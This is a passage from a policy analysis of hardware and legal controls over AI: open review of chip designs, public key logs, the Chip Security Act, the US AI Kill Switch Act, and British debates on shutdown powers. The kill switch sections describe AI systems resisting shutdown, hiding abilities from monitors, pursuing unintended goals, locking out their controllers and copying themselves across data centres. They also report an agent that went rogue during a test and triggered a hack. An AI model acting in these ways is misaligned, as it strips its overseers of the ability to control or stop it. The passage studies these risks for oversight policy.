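One answer to the fear of backdoors is to publish the design and let everyone's experts examine it. Aarne and Petrie name three open projects that a guarantee processor could build on: OpenTitan and Caliptra, both designs for security circuits, and seL4, the operating-system kernel that has been proved correct. They think a slow, open process with expert review could produce more secure chips than commercial designers do, because those designers are usually rushing to release the next product.

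Publishing the design might not be enough to reveal a subtle, deliberate weakness. Aarne and Petrie therefore propose that rival countries review the design together and make the designers justify every choice. If a designer picked an unusual constant for an encryption circuit and could not explain why it was better than the alternatives, the reviewers would replace it. Countries that still didn't trust the result could create a new design together.

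This should work best for firmware and processor logic, where reviewers can check the details or even prove them correct. The sealed enclosure is harder, because physical security is a less developed science. Aarne and Petrie suggest having each bloc build the enclosures for its rival's chips, since each would want to make one that the other could not open. The arrangement would not extend to the processor inside, because the bloc that built it could hide a flaw in the licence mechanism and use it to restrict the other bloc's chips.

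Auditors would also need to watch the factories, since a factory could make chips that differ from the published design. They could watch the key holders through a public log. If chips accepted only rules that appeared in the log, the key holders could not secretly send a special rule to one country's chips. Some web browsers already refuse a website's security certificate unless it appears in a public log, and in 2015 Google used such logs to catch the security company Symantec issuing certificates for Google's websites without permission.

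Openness and auditing can therefore ease much of the fear of hidden control, but they don't address objections to control that is disclosed. If the published design lets the US government disable a chip by refusing a licence, a Chinese buyer who has checked every circuit is still exposed to that power. Only sharing control of the keys or leaving out the switch would change that.

### The Chip Security Act

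The Chip Security Act would give most of the decisions to one official, the US commerce secretary. In the March 2026 text that Rehman quotes, the secretary consults the departments of State, Defense and Energy, then chooses which security mechanism an exported chip must have. The options include location checks and audits. None of the provisions that Rehman quotes involves stopping a chip.

Companies would have to tell the Commerce Department when a mechanism could not confirm that a chip was where it should be, or when there was evidence of tampering. The department would be allowed, but not required, to record the location and user of every exported advanced chip. Rehman would require these records because they could help verify a future treaty. A government would also know from them whose chips it could threaten.

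The secretary would have two years to assess stronger mechanisms and up to two more to require them. In the original version of May 2025, the assessment was due after one year, and the secretary had to require any suitable mechanisms the assessment identified. Under the March text, the secretary "may" require them but does not have to. If that text had become law in December 2026, the basic mechanisms would have been due by December 2027 and the stronger ones possibly not until December 2030.

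On 8 December 2026 a senior House Republican released a defence bill that includes new requirements for businesses to track their chips. Shepardson and Freifeld (2026) report in *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions* that the House could vote on it that week. The bill would also require a licence for remote access to AI chips, and it would give Congress power over exports of advanced chips, so the president's officials would no longer decide alone.

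### The AI Kill Switch Act

Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced a separate bill on 23 July 2026 that is about stopping AI systems rather than tracking chips. Days earlier, OpenAI had disclosed that an AI agent had gone rogue during a security test and triggered a hack of the AI company Hugging Face (Rozen, 2026, *AI ‘kill switch’ bill floated by US House lawmakers*). Moran justified the bill by saying that people must keep the ability to control the technology they build (quoted in Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, *Lawmakers push AI kill switch after OpenAI models go rogue*).

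The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would require some companies to be able to stop an AI model answering, cut off its users and shut the system down. It would apply if the computing used to develop the system would cost more than $100 million at American cloud prices and the company offering it to others had earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year.

The secretary of homeland security could order a company to do any of these things after a "covered incident". There are four kinds:

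- The system interferes with a lawful instruction to shut it down.
- It does something unintended that kills at least ten people or causes at least $100 million in damage.
- It hides an ability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism.
- It pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend, which the bill calls a loss of control.

None of these counts if it happens during structured testing. The order must be proportionate, and the secretary must consider milder steps, such as throttling, when writing the detailed rules.

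The secretary must consult the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence before giving an order, but neither can veto it, so in effect the secretary decides alone. Because the secretary also updates the definitions of which companies and systems the law covers, and decides what the market price of computing is, the secretary would have a large say in who has to obey an order.

Most of the checks apply only after the secretary issues an order. The company has 48 hours to ask the secretary to reconsider and must obey in the meantime. The secretary then has five days to answer, and no answer counts as a refusal. The company can also challenge the order in a federal appeals court within 60 days. The secretary must report each order to Congress. These checks could correct a mistake, but an AI service that hospitals relied on might be off for a week before anyone outside the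 department had ruled on the order.

The bill binds companies rather than chips, so a company could still refuse. The fine for defying an order is up to $20 million a day. A company that earns $500 million a year from its system, or about $1.4 million a day, would probably obey. One that earns $50 billion a year, or about $137 million a day, could afford to keep refusing while it went to court. If the secretary controlled the chips' licences instead, no company could keep refusing for longer than its current licence lasted. The order would then be more effective in a real emergency, but much more dangerous if the secretary was wrong.

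The bill's definitions may also miss the kind of incident that prompted it. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill Into House* (2026) points out that the Hugging Face breach began inside a test and involved a model that OpenAI had not released. In late November the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee, and Lieu wanted Congress to pass it before the session ended.

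### Who should give the order?

*Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?* (Frazier and Klaassen, 2026), an article in Lawfare, argues that it remains "dangerously unclear" who would use a kill switch, what it would turn off and when that would be justified. The AI Kill Switch Act specifies who would use the switch but is much vaguer about when, since its reference to pursuing an unintended goal could cover anything from an attack on the power grid to a chatbot that keeps recommending the wrong product.

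In *AI Kill Switches*, Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji (2026), researchers at CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, explain that different organisations control different switches. A network company can block an internet address, an AI developer can cut off a customer, and a data centre can disconnect one chip or the whole building. Before giving an order, an official would need to know where the incident was coming from, which measure would stop it with the least disruption, who controlled that measure and how to check that it had worked.

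This suggests that who decides should depend on how much damage a mistake would do. If a criminal is using a commercial model, the developer can close the account without asking anyone. If an agent has escaped its developer's control and copied itself to several data centres, somebody needs the authority to order many companies to act at once, and there may not be time to collect four signatures.

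Critics of the American bill doubt that a kill switch would help. The Washington Examiner's *An ‘AI kill switch’ won’t stop doomsday. It will cause it* (2026) opens with the kind of scenario it says inspired the bill, in which an AI has changed the passwords on its own servers and locked out its human controllers. An order to the company would achieve little in that case, but an expiring chip licence might still work.

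Britain has had a similar debate. Alex Sobel, a Labour MP, proposed letting a government minister order the shutdown of data centres, or of AI systems running in them, in an emergency (the text is in ControlAI's *Alex Sobel's amendment*). ITPro's *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security* reports that the Liberal Democrat Tim Clement-Jones called for similar powers in the House of Lords as a "vital safety net" against a runaway system.

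The government rejected the idea in September 2026. *You're still going to be steamrolled by the super intelligences* (Hale, 2026) opens with the warning that superintelligences created in the United States would overwhelm Britain anyway. Earlier that year, a minister had rejected a different amendment, on reporting AI risks, partly because the bill was "technology-agnostic" (TheyWorkForYou, *Clause 15*).

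The warning about American systems is fair about how far a British order could reach, but it doesn't justify having no power over data centres in Britain. A minister who could shut those down might still stop an attack running on them. ITPro's article adds that British companies need to rely less on foreign technology. Chip licences would increase that dependence, because another government could stop a country that neither makes advanced chips nor holds a key from using its own data centres.
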